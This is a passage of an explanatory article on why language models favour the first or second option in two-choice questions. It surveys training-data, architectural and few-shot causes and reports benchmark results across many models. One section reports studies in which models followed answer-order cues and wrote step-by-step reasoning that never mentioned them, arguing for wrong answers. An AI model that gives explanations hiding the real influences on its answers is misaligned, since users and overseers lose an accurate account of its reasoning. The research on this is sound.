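- the endowment, the founding year and the student numbers of universities

Each task came in two directions, such as "larger" and "smaller", making 18 variants. The prompts were sentences for the model to complete, like "among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is". They closely resembled "A or B" questions but joined the names with "and". The researchers took the model's choice from the probabilities at the first token where the two names differ, and tested every pair in both orders.

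They then tried to predict each checkpoint's choices with a logistic regression on three features: how often each name had appeared in the training text so far, which name came first in the prompt, and the true values. A logistic regression adds log-odds, which is the same as multiplying odds, as in the toaster example. To see which feature mattered most at a checkpoint, the researchers removed each in turn and measured how much worse the predictions became.

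The model's choices usually depended most on name frequency early in training, then on option position, and finally on the true values, though some tasks skipped a phase. At the earliest public checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, after 9 billion tokens, frequency dominated in 15 of the 18 variants. The model tended to choose the more familiar name even when the prompt asked for the smaller thing, where that name is usually wrong.

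When comparing the areas of countries, the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters stayed in the position phase throughout the training that the researchers examined. The 13-billion model moved on to the correct comparison after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. Mention order stopped being the main influence on this task in the larger OLMo-2 models, although the tests by Lehmann and colleagues showed that it still has some influence on finished models.

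Chan and colleagues checked what the position feature was measuring by sorting pairs into four groups. A model could choose whichever name came first in both orders, choose whichever came second in both orders, choose the correct name both times, or choose the wrong name both times. They published the results for the 32-billion model at checkpoints where position mattered a lot, along with country area at the end of training for contrast:

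| Task | Tokens seen | Always first | Always second | Always correct | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 84 billion | 0.1% | 72.5% | 19.5% | 7.9% |
| Box office | 1 trillion | 42.3% | 0.3% | 43.2% | 14.2% |
| Founding year | 1 trillion | 0.9% | 34.1% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Student numbers | 5 trillion | 37.2% | 0.3% | 53.2% | 9.3% |
| Country area | 5 trillion | 8.2% | 4.6% | 78.1% | 9.1% |

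The birth-year row is the only one where the model chose by position in most pairs. When it chooses by position, it answers a pair correctly in one order and incorrectly in the other, so its accuracy on birth years was about 56%. If the more recently born person had always come second, it would have scored 92%.

These percentages show how many pairs the order decided, not how strongly the model favoured a position. If a model has almost no evidence about two people's ages, a 51% preference for the second name is counted the same way as a 90% preference.

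The table also shows that the model did not favour the same position for every type of question. At 1 trillion tokens, it leaned towards the first name for box office and the second for founding year. The box-office and student-number results are the opposite of what the last-option rule predicts.

One possible reason for the lean is that writers often list events from earliest to latest, which puts the more recent one second, but list films or universities from largest to smallest, which puts the larger one first. All four rows with a strong lean fit this pattern. However, the example prompts about dates begin with "Between the two", while those about amounts begin with "By" and the quantity in question, so the lean may come from the wording instead. Running the four-way sorting on "born earlier" and "lower-grossing" would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that had learned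 the usual order of such lists should then lean toward the opposite position.

### What Chan and colleagues traced to the data

To find causes, the researchers trained much smaller models of 163 million parameters from scratch and changed the training text. These models were too small to learn the comparisons from ordinary text, so the researchers added sentences that stated correct comparisons in the same form as the test prompts. They varied how much of the text these sentences made up:

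| Share of comparison sentences | What the small models did on country area |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | went from frequency to position and stayed there |
| 0.1% | went through a short position phase, then began to compare correctly after about 2,500 training steps |
| 1% | went straight from frequency to correct comparison within the first 1,000 steps |

More relevant training data thus shortened the position phase and eventually removed it. This is expected from the table of losses, because position improves a model's predictions less as the model gets better at the comparison itself.

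The frequency phase had a different cause. In ordinary text, a few countries appear constantly and most appear rarely. When Chan and colleagues evened out how often each country was mentioned, the frequency phase became much weaker and the models learned the comparison sooner. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) reports a similar result in a simpler setting, where small transformers learned a crude count of symbols first and the correct rule later. They learned faster when the training examples made the crude count useless.

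Neither experiment with the small models explains why they preferred a position. Chan and colleagues suggest that the position heuristic depends on syntactic patterns in the data, but they didn't vary how often the correct name came second. They also leave open whether the preference uses anything like induction heads. The preference appeared even in the models trained without added comparison sentences, so it could have come from ordinary text, the network's design, or chance during training.

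### Could the architecture be the cause?

In most language models, each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this restriction, called causal masking, favours the beginning of a text. The first token can influence the last one directly or through the tokens in between, and each extra layer adds more of these indirect routes. In a simplified network with only attention and enough layers, nearly all the influence comes from the first token.

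In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to look up the label of an item among eight labelled items. The matching item was equally likely to appear in any position, so the training data gave no reason to prefer one. The networks still did better when it appeared early, and adding layers strengthened this effect. Positional encodings, which encode tokens' positions or the distances between them, partly counteracted the effect by favouring nearby tokens.

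Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, studied networks before any training at all. Without the shortcuts that let information bypass a layer, the influence of a token at a fraction $x$ of the way through a long text, in a network of $H$ layers, is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With two layers, this is 2.3 for a token a tenth of the way through, 0.69 at the halfway point and 0.11 at nine tenths. The shortcuts add a separate spike at the last token. Untrained GPT-2 and Qwen2 networks showed the same pattern, with tokens at the two ends having the most influence.

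The spike at the very last token doesn't explain the last-option rule, because that token isn't the second option. When GPT-3 chose between the toaster and the pencil, the last token was the "A" that began its own reply. The advantage for early tokens would favour the toaster, and the pull of positional encodings towards nearby tokens would favour the pencil. The theory doesn't predict which effect would be stronger in a short question. Chowdhury also cautions that influence in this sense doesn't directly measure how accurately a model retrieves information.

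The OLMo-2 results are also hard to explain by a fixed architectural preference, because the same checkpoint leaned towards the first name in one task and the second in another. Something the model learned must at least help determine the direction.

Other experiments suggest that position preferences depend on data and architecture together. When Wu and colleagues trained networks on data that favoured the first and last positions, networks with positional encodings learned both preferences. Networks with causal masking but no positional encodings learned only the preference for the first. In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), Salvatore, Wang and Zhang trained GPT-2 and Llama networks from scratch to recall lists of 64 items. Networks trained to recall the last few items had better recall near the end, as expected from their training data. Networks trained to recall the whole list in any order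 tended to start from the beginning, although the task weighted every position equally. An older kind of network that also reads from left to right did the same. T5, which can read its whole input in both directions, did not.

### Retraining with the order balanced

An experiment can separate the explanations by keeping the architecture fixed and changing the order in the training text. The nearest existing experiment comes from search. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) further trained eight pretrained models to match queries with documents. Depending on the version of the training data, the relevant passage was always at the beginning of the document, always in the middle, always at the end, or equally often in each place.

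All eight models came to prefer the position that their training data favoured. Before this training, some had preferred the beginning and others the end, so the data reversed the original preference in several cases. Balanced data reduced the models' sensitivity to position by 56% to 87% on tests designed to measure it. Traces of the original preferences remained inside some models.

This is good evidence that training data can override an existing preference, but search models don't answer questions, and their documents are much longer than "a toaster or a pencil". The copying experiments by Veitsman and colleagues are closer to text prediction. There was no theoretical reason for their models to find the next character more easily than the previous one, yet pretrained models were consistently better at finding the next. Further training on the task removed this gap in the cases where theory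 predicted that the skill would extend to longer strings. Here too, pretraining seems to have produced an asymmetry that the architecture did not require.

For "A or B" questions, one could train three copies of a small model on text in which the correct answer comes second 70%, 50% and 30% of the time. A swap test would then measure each copy's lean. In the toaster example with weak evidence, the odds for the second option were 14 to 9 in one order and 7 to 2 in the other. Multiplying these cancels the effect of content, and the square root of the product gives back the 7 to 3 that came from position. If $s$ stands for these odds and $p$ for the share of correct answers that come second, the results should roughly follow

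$$\ln s = a + b \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the order in the added questions is the only cause, $a$ is zero and the lean reverses between the 70% copy and the 30% copy. If the architecture is the only cause, $b$ is zero and all three copies lean the same way. Each copy would need several runs from different random starting points, because a lean that changes direction from run to run on balanced text would point to chance.

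The experiment would need little computing time. Chan and colleagues trained each of their small models in about two hours on four graphics processors, and they wrote the added comparison sentences themselves, so they could control the order exactly. A lean that remained in the balanced copy would be harder to interpret, because ordinary text also contains chronological lists, rankings and comparisons, and balancing only the questions would leave those unchanged.

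Another check requires no training. OLMo-2's training text is public, so one could count how often sentences that name two films put the higher-grossing one first, and how often sentences that name two universities put the newer one second. If the model learned its preferences from the order of names in text, both should happen more than half the time.

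## How earlier answers in the prompt teach the pattern

A language model can also pick up a preference for one position from its prompt, without any change to its parameters. If the prompt contains several answered questions before the new one, the model computes its next word from those answers as well as from the new question.

Ordinary training text encourages models to pick up the pattern from earlier answers. A web page of quiz questions usually has one writer, so if the correct answer to each of the first four questions was the second option, the fifth is more likely to be the second option too. A model that adjusts to the pattern on each page will predict the rest of that page better, whatever order writers favor on average.

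Few-shot examples are solved questions included in a prompt, usually to show a model what task to do and what an answer should look like. The choice and order of these examples can also affect the model's answers in unintended ways.

### What GPT-3 picked up from a few examples

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed GPT-3 four labelled sentences from film reviews, then asked it to label others as positive or negative. They used a version with 2.7 billion parameters, compared with the full model's 175 billion. Changing only the order of the four examples could move its accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than chance, to 93.4%. With two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative one came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

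Two tendencies explain much of this. GPT-3 favoured the label most common among the examples, and also labels near the end of the prompt. The second tendency could outweigh the first. After three positive examples followed by one negative, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the reviews negative.

The same thing happened when the answers were names and places. When GPT-3 was tested on completing statements of fact, about half of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, although a repeat was correct only about a quarter of the time. It overused the last example's answer by 16 percentage points and the first example's by 8.5.

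These are preferences for particular words. "Negative" is the same word in every example, but the answers to Lacker's questions (an elephant, a toaster and so on) had only their place after "or" in common. To continue that pattern, a model has to track where each answer stood in its question. This is plausible, because the list experiments by Zhou and by Gur-Arieh and colleagues show that models can represent an item's place in a list.

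### Calibration with an empty question

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction. To measure the bias, they keep the prompt and its examples but replace the new review with text with no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then give both labels equal probability. With one of their prompts, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, which shows how much the prompt and the model's existing bias favoured that label when there was no review to classify.

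They then divide the probability of each answer to a real question by its probability for the empty one, and choose the answer with the higher result:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{P(a \mid \text{question})}{P(a \mid \text{N/A})}$$

Suppose GPT-3 gives a real review a 60% probability of being positive. Without the correction, it would label the review positive. With the correction, "Positive" scores 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and "Negative" scores 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the label changes to negative. The correction raises the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

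The correction often raised accuracy a lot. When the full-sized GPT-3 sorted news articles by topic after four examples, its average accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9%. On a few other tasks, accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly. The result also depends on the choice of empty input. In one sentiment test, the correction raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.2% with "N/A" but only to 69.1% with "the". Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs in their main experiments.

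The method needs a small change for "A or B" questions. If both options are "N/A", the answer "N/A" doesn't show which position the model chose. Two invented words would work better, as in "Which is heavier, a blicket or a dax?" Asking in both orders would help control for any slight preference the model might have for one of the words. The correction removes a bias towards the second option whether it came from training or the prompt, so it can improve the answers without revealing the cause.

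### When the answer is always "(A)"

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in the few-shot examples so that the correct answer was always "(A)". They then asked GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 to reason step by step about new questions from 13 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems on which earlier models had done badly.

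According to the summary in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), both models often chose the option in the favoured position, and their written reasoning never mentioned the reordering. When that option was wrong, they still produced detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, but this figure also covers a second test, in which the user suggested a wrong answer, so the reordering alone may have reduced accuracy by less. The first option was also the one labelled "(A)", so the models may have been following the label rather than the position.

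A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence about whether option order affected its answer. If Lacker had asked GPT-3 why a pencil is heavier than a toaster, it would probably have given a reason about pencils rather than mentioning the order of the options.

Models trained to reason at length before answering acknowledge the influence of some cues more often than ordinary models do. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) put a black square next to the correct option in every example, then next to an option that could be wrong in the new question. When the square changed a model's answer, the three reasoning models acknowledged its influence in 17%, 25% and 35% of cases, compared with 3% for the best ordinary model.

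A model can describe a visible black square as a hint, but position seems harder to acknowledge. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) repeated the answer-order test on newer models with five BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Each task offers two choices, such as which of two sentences is sarcastic, so the tasks are closer to "A or B" questions than a four-option exam is. The correct answer was always the first option in the examples. The researchers then ran a swap test on new questions.

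The resulting accuracy gaps were moderate, and reasoning models were about as susceptible as ordinary models. Reasoning models rarely mentioned position when it changed their answers, and they were hardly better than ordinary models at disclosing this cue. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models mention influences that sound like reasonable grounds for an answer, such as a professor's opinion, and leave out those that don't, such as "the answer has been first every time."

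By 2026 some leading models had almost stopped following the pattern. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro three solved medical exam questions whose answers were all B, followed by one of 100 new questions. When B was wrong, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. Position hardly affected their answers, so the fact that their explanations never mentioned it is no sign of concealment.

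The same models did follow other cues in the prompt. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct, the models chose it between 74% and 85% of the time. So three Bs in a row were a weak influence on questions that the models could already answer, since they got 86% to 92% right without any cue. The effect might have been larger with a longer run of examples or harder questions. Examples also still affect some recent models. Li and colleagues found that five examples widened DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy gap between positions from 1.6 to 10.1 points, though they made little difference to GPT-5.2.

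### The first two answers in Lacker's session

Lacker started every session with the same five solved questions, on subjects such as life expectancy and American presidents. None of them offered two options, so they did not show a pattern of choosing the second. His own questions may have shown that pattern, if he asked them one after another in the same prompt.

*Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* suggests that Lacker kept earlier answers in the prompt, but doesn't prove it. He asked GPT-3 for its favourite animal and then asked only "Why?". GPT-3 replied that dogs are loyal and friendly, which it could hardly have done unless its previous answer was still in the prompt. But a question about a giraffe's eyes appears twice under the same heading, so he may have started again with a fresh prompt in between.

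If the five weight questions did share a prompt, then when GPT-3 reached "a toaster or a pencil", the prompt already contained two "A or B" questions, both answered with the second option. GPT-3's answer, "pencil", was wrong but fitted the pattern, and it stayed in the prompt as a third example for the next two questions.

Two hypothetical models with no information about weights illustrate how little the transcript reveals about the cause. The first learned from its training text to choose the second option 75% of the time, regardless of the session. The other starts with no preference and estimates one from the answers so far. After $n$ answers that were all second, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such estimates, gives the second option a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$.

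| Question | Habit from training | Pattern from the session |
|---|---|---|
| a mouse or an elephant | 75% | 50% |
| a mouse or a toaster | 75% | 67% |
| a toaster or a pencil | 75% | 75% |
| a paper clip or a can of soda | 75% | 80% |
| a football player or a car | 75% | 83% |

The pencil is equally likely under both models. The second option would be the answer all five times in 24% of sessions under the first model and 17% under the second, so the five answers barely favour one explanation over the other. GPT-3 also had some knowledge of weights, which makes the explanations even harder to tell apart. The question about the mouse and the elephant came before any example answers, so it could in principle reveal a habit from training. But it was also the question GPT-3 was most likely to get right from knowledge alone.

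Simply repeating recent answers doesn't seem to explain why GPT-3 chose the pencil. The answer just before that question was "A toaster is heavier than a mouse." A tendency to repeat recent answers, like the one GPT-3 showed in the fact-completion test, would have made it more likely to choose "toaster", which was correct. Whatever led it to choose the pencil outweighed any such tendency.

The session also contained a pattern unrelated to position. The mouse was an option in both of the first two questions and was the wrong answer each time. In the second question the correct answer was the new option, the toaster, and in the third the new option was the pencil. A model that had learned to pick the new option would have made the same mistake. Asking about "a pencil or a toaster" at that point would have distinguished the two patterns, because the new option would then have come first.

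### An experiment that could separate the causes

The way to find out is to control what comes before the question:

1. Choose many pairs of things whose weights the model is unsure about, and ask about each pair in both orders. Use a fresh prompt every time, so that no answer can influence the next.
2. Repeat the questions with four other weight comparisons in front of them, already answered correctly. None of the things in these examples should appear in the new question.
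3. Make three versions of the examples by exchanging their options. The correct answer comes second in all four, first in all four, or second in two and first in two. The facts and the answers stay the same, so only the order differs.
4. In the balanced version, use all six possible arrangements equally often, because GPT-3 gave more weight to the most recent examples.

One can then calculate the model's lean from its probabilities for each pair in the two orders. The two explanations predict different results:

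| Examples before the question | Habit from training only | Pattern from the prompt only |
|---|---|---|
| None | leans to second | no lean |
| Balanced | leans to second | no lean |
| All second | leans to second | leans to second |
| All first | leans to second | leans to first |

Lacker's pencil question, if it came in a running prompt, belongs in the third row, where the predictions agree. A real model may well show a mixture of habit and influence from the examples. With invented numbers, the odds from position alone might favour the second option by 7 to 3 in a fresh prompt and by 4 to 1 after four second-place answers, but be even after four first-place answers. The examples would then be strong enough to cancel the habit but not to reverse it.

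Skewing the examples in both directions is important because the effects may not mirror each other. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used the small model Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos were correct. Human judges accepted 56.5% of the answers in one set. The model accepted 86% of them with three "Yes" examples and one "No", and 58% with three "No" examples and one "Yes". The researchers attribute the difference to the model's existing bias towards "Yes". That explanation is incomplete, because with balanced examples the model accepted about 55%, slightly fewer than the humans did.

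Each of those two skews relied on a single set of four examples, and the mostly-"Yes" set also had a different mix of question types. In another part of the study, Ahmad and colleagues tried five different examples one at a time, and accuracy ranged from 53% to 71%. An experiment on option order would therefore need many sets of examples, because the choice of examples could easily hide the effect of option order.

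Another version could let the model's own answers accumulate in the prompt, as they may have done for Lacker. *B-score* (2025) describes a similar comparison, in which a model answers the same question 30 times in fresh prompts and then 30 times in one conversation where it can see its earlier answers. Seeing its earlier answers may lead a model to vary its choices, so keeping them in the prompt could weaken or strengthen a position preference.

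OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can now run the experiment on the model Lacker used. Researchers could use an open text predictor such as OLMo-2 instead. The results would show how that model combines its existing tendencies with the prompt, but GPT-3 may have combined them differently.

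## Which position current models favour

Some current language models favour the first option and others the second, and a model's preference can reverse when the labels or the wording change. In English, the preference is mostly small in the largest models, and it usually shrinks further when a model reasons before answering.

### Rivers, mountains and chilli peppers

In October 2025, Lehmann and colleagues published the test closest to Lacker's questions. They had ten models compare rivers by length, mountains and buildings by height, cities and countries by population, stadiums by capacity, universities by student numbers, chemical elements by atomic number, chilli peppers by hotness, and people by social media followers. The models came from the Llama 3, OLMo-2, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, so even the largest is much smaller than the leading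 models of 2026.

Each pair appeared in 12 prompts, which used six wordings with the items in both orders. Three wordings asked for the greater item and three for the lesser. A typical prompt contained the question "Which river is longer?", the names of two rivers joined by "or", and an instruction to reply with the name only. The options had no letters, so label bias could not affect the answers.

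The researchers measured the effect of order as a ratio:

$$RR = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{larger item first})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{larger item second})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that order makes no difference. Ratios below 1 were inverted, so the published figures show the size of the effect but not its direction. Qwen3-1.7B had the ratio of almost 2 mentioned earlier. If a model with that ratio got half the questions right overall, it would be right 67% of the time in one order and 33% in the other. The corresponding ratio was between about 1.1 and 1.25 for fame and lower still for word association. In most of the small and mid-sized models, order mattered more than whether the model's own figures ranked the two items correctly.

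Inverting the ratios also makes order look slightly stronger relative to the other cues, because random variation can then only raise its figure. This hardly matters for a ratio near 2, but it could matter for a model in which order has little effect.

Lehmann and colleagues note that the direction can reverse between model families, and also between questions that ask for the greater item and questions that ask for the lesser. A model with a fixed position preference could produce the second kind of reversal, because the ratio depends on where the larger item is, even when the correct answer is the smaller one. For example, a model that always leans towards the second option does better at identifying the longer of two rivers when the longer one comes second, and better at identifying the shorter when the longer one comes first. The reversal between families, however, suggests that different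 models favour different positions.

In a swap test by Lehmann and colleagues, option order affected larger models less than smaller ones. The researchers took questions where a model's answer agreed with both its own figures and a prediction based on order, fame and word association, then exchanged the two names and asked again. OLMo2-32B and Mistral-24B kept their answer on roughly 80% of these questions. Smaller models, such as Qwen3-1.7B and especially OLMo2-7B, often switched to the other item, against their own figures. The OLMo2-7B result fits the training results of Chan and colleagues, in which the same-sized OLMo-2 model never left the position phase when comparing the areas of countries.

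### Moral judgments in six languages

*Same Judgment, Different Yes*, from October 2026, covers newer models but tests moral judgments instead of factual answers. Eight models read up to 105 short stories in six languages and judged what the characters had done. Some questions named two options, as in "wrong or right?", and the researchers varied which word came first. On average the order had little effect, but it did matter for particular models and languages, most clearly for Mistral Medium 3.5.

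Another part of the study shows a direction. After a yes-or-no question about a story, the models chose between two complete statements, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did", each marked with a letter. Both orders appeared. The paper reports half the difference between the two positions, and adding 50 percentage points converts this into the share of choices that went to the second statement:

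| Model | Chose the second statement |
|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54% |
| GPT-6 luna | 52% |
| GPT-6.1 sol | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 51% |

All eight averages lean towards the second option, though most are close to even. This is the best evidence that recent models prefer the second of two options. But the models answered with letters after reading full statements, and there was no correct answer for them to know.

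The wording of the question had a larger effect than position. When the question asked whether an act was wrong, the models favoured the statement containing "wrong" by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 5 for the second position. An "A or B" question names both options, so this wording effect should mostly cancel out.

Haonan Huang, who worked on that study, had earlier tested ten models on harder moral cases in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026). Huang asked the models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it, and printed "yes" before "no" or the other way round. This separates a preference for a position from a preference for a word. Both Gemini models favoured the word printed first, while every Claude model with a sizable lean favoured the word printed last. Haiku 4.5 chose the last word about two thirds of the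 time, and Sonnet 4.5 about 60% of the time when it answered without reasoning, though some of their replies gave no usable answer.

These directions did not hold for other labels. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite leaned towards the first option when the answers were "yes" and "no", but towards the last with neutral labels. Huang concludes that the direction depends on the test format and is not fixed for a developer's models. The size of the bias also depends on the format. Haiku 4.5 favoured the second option in both studies, but by about 17 percentage points with "yes" and "no" and only 4 with the full statements. The dilemmas were also harder than many of the stories, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

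### Preferences for the first option

Other two-option tests found the opposite bias. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three sets of five countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They varied the order of the sets and the labels independently, so every set appeared equally often in each position and with each label. An unbiased model would therefore have chosen each position and each label 50% of the time. Over 5,447 usable answers, GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time. When the labels were letters, it also chose B over C 74% of the time.

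The preference for the first option varied a lot with the prompt:

| Prompt | GPT-4 chose the first option |
|---|---|
| Letters as labels | 54% |
| Symbols as labels | 73% |
| "Which is closer?" | 70% |
| "Which is farther?" | 56% |
| No explanation requested | 68% |
| Explanation requested | 58% |

GPT-4 chose B 92% of the time with the most ordinary prompt, which listed A, B and C in alphabetical order and asked which set was closer. B was also the first of the two options, so both biases favoured it.

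In a second experiment, which used single words instead of sets, the first option won 64% of 64,800 trials, according to *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), Columbia Business School's press release about the research. GPT-4 chose the first option only 54% of the time when the labels were letters, so the release overstates the bias when it says that tools like ChatGPT overwhelmingly favour the first option however one writes the prompt. The experiments also used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

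Brucks and Toubia also ran the task on Llama 3.1 and GPT-3, which chose the first option 58% and 53% of the time. GPT-3's slight preference for the first option is the opposite of what Lacker's five answers suggest, but the last-option rule could still hold for his questions, because comparing labelled sets is a different task and the preference changes so much between prompts.

In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o mini that a son could build a Lego castle and a daughter could design a garden for it, then asked which child was smarter. The model picked whichever child was option a, so someone who tried only one order could easily mistake the result for gender bias. With one trial in each order, this is only an illustration. The first option also had the first letter, so the example can't separate the effect of position from that of the label.

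A reward model scores possible replies, and developers use its scores to train a language model to give better ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions that listed four possible answers in an ordinary sentence, without letters, such as "the answer is either W, X, Y or Z". They moved the correct answer between the first and last places and measured how often it got the highest score.

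Four of the five reward models did better overall when the correct answer came first. The exception, an older model based on DeBERTa, strongly favoured the last answer, with gaps of 13 to 37 percentage points depending on the subject. All five models showed some bias when the options were labelled with letters.

### What four-option exams add

The largest recent comparison of models is the October 2026 study by Li and colleagues, which used the roughly 14,000 questions of the MMLU exam. The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy drops when the correct answer moves from the model's best position to its worst. "Examples" means five solved questions in the prompt, and "reasoning" means the prompt asked the model to think step by step.

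| Model | Direct answer | With examples | With reasoning | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

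With solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, lost 56.9 points of accuracy when the correct answer moved from A to B, so it must have chosen A on a large share of the questions. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples may have contributed, because the answers in them may not have been spread evenly over the letters. The same examples made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B.

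Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias. The table supports this for the step from 1.7 billion parameters to 8 billion, but above 8 billion, bias does not consistently fall with size. When answering directly, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a wider gap than the 8-billion one, and DeepSeek-V4 had a wider gap than the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2's gaps in English were all below 10 points, but its widest came with both examples and reasoning, the condition in which most other models had their narrowest.

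Language can matter as much as size. The researchers repeated the test with reasoning prompts in four other languages:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
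| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Gaps were generally wider outside English, but no language was the hardest for every model. GPT-5.2's only large gap was in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was in Arabic. A model's weaker knowledge in a language would widen the gap, but that alone is unlikely to explain a large gap in just one language.

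Small gaps may be due to chance. The gap between a model's best and worst scores can't be negative, so even an unbiased model will usually show one. With 1,425 questions in each of the tests in other languages, chance could produce a gap of up to about two points for a model that gets 80% right. Differences such as 1.6 versus 3.2 points therefore mean little, while gaps of 20 points are well beyond chance.

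None of this shows which option the same models would choose in an "A or B" question. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, some models avoided option D, which could be because of its letter or because it came last. A two-option question has no D, and its last option is B, a label that GPT-4 strongly preferred to C. Four-option exams are better evidence of how much order can matter than of which of two options a model will favour.

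### Why the direction changes

Labels explain some of the disagreement. When Brucks and Toubia replaced letters with symbols, GPT-4's preference for the first option rose from 54% to 73%. Brucks and Toubia suggest that the model relied more on order when the labels were less informative. Zheng and colleagues had found the opposite with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose accuracy hardly depended on position without the letters. But they had removed the labels altogether, and their questions had correct answers that the model could often identify. Removing familiar labels can therefore either expose a preference for a position or remove most of an apparent one.

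A preference for a particular answer word can also look like a preference for a position. According to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), replacing the neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to B by 31% to 203% in English. The models tended to answer "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement. Someone who counted only how often they chose the second option would have mistaken this for a growing preference for the second position.

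The wording of the question also matters. In Brucks and Toubia's task, the reference set came first, so the first option was closer to it on the page. If GPT-4 had confused this closeness with similarity, it should have favoured the first option when asked which set was closer and the last when asked which was farther. It chose the first option 70% of the time for "closer" and 56% of the time for "farther", so the preference weakened but did not reverse. On average, GPT-4 chose the first option about 13 percentage points more often than chance. "Closer" raised that figure by about 7 points, and "farther" lowered it by about the same amount.

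Training after the initial stage can reverse a model's position preference. *JBBQ* (2024), a Japanese test of social bias with three options per question, compares models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. The correct answers were spread evenly over the three positions. Before this training, a model called LLMJP chose the first option 73% of the time. Afterwards, it chose the third option 79% of the time and the first only 0.3%. In a different model with 13 billion parameters, the same kind of training raised the share of first-option answers from 48% to 63%. A newer model with 70 billion parameters chose the three options fairly evenly both before and after.

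The comparison doesn't show which part of the later training caused these changes. The cause could be the order of the answers in the training examples, or it could be the reward model. If a reward model gives a correct answer a higher score when it comes first, a language model trained on those scores could learn to favour the first option. Fein and colleagues raise this concern but didn't test whether language models pick up the bias. Whatever the cause, a finished model may not favour the position its original training text would suggest, so one can't infer the habits of the people who wrote that text from the model's preference.

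A position preference looks smaller on easy questions, because option order changes few answers when a model has strong evidence, as in the earlier example of the toaster and the pencil. Huang found the same pattern in the moral dilemmas. The question's format mattered a lot when a model's separate ratings of the two courses of action were nearly tied, and hardly at all when they clearly favoured one.

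A small average effect can therefore mean that a model has little bias or that most of the questions were easy for it. Gemini 3 Flash looked almost unbiased in Huang's simplest comparison because only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, and its bias towards "no" worked against its bias towards the first word. The effect of position can also vary widely by subject. For one of the reward models, based on Llama 3.1, moving the correct answer between first and last place changed accuracy by 24 points on school mathematics but by at most about 3 points on each of three other tests.

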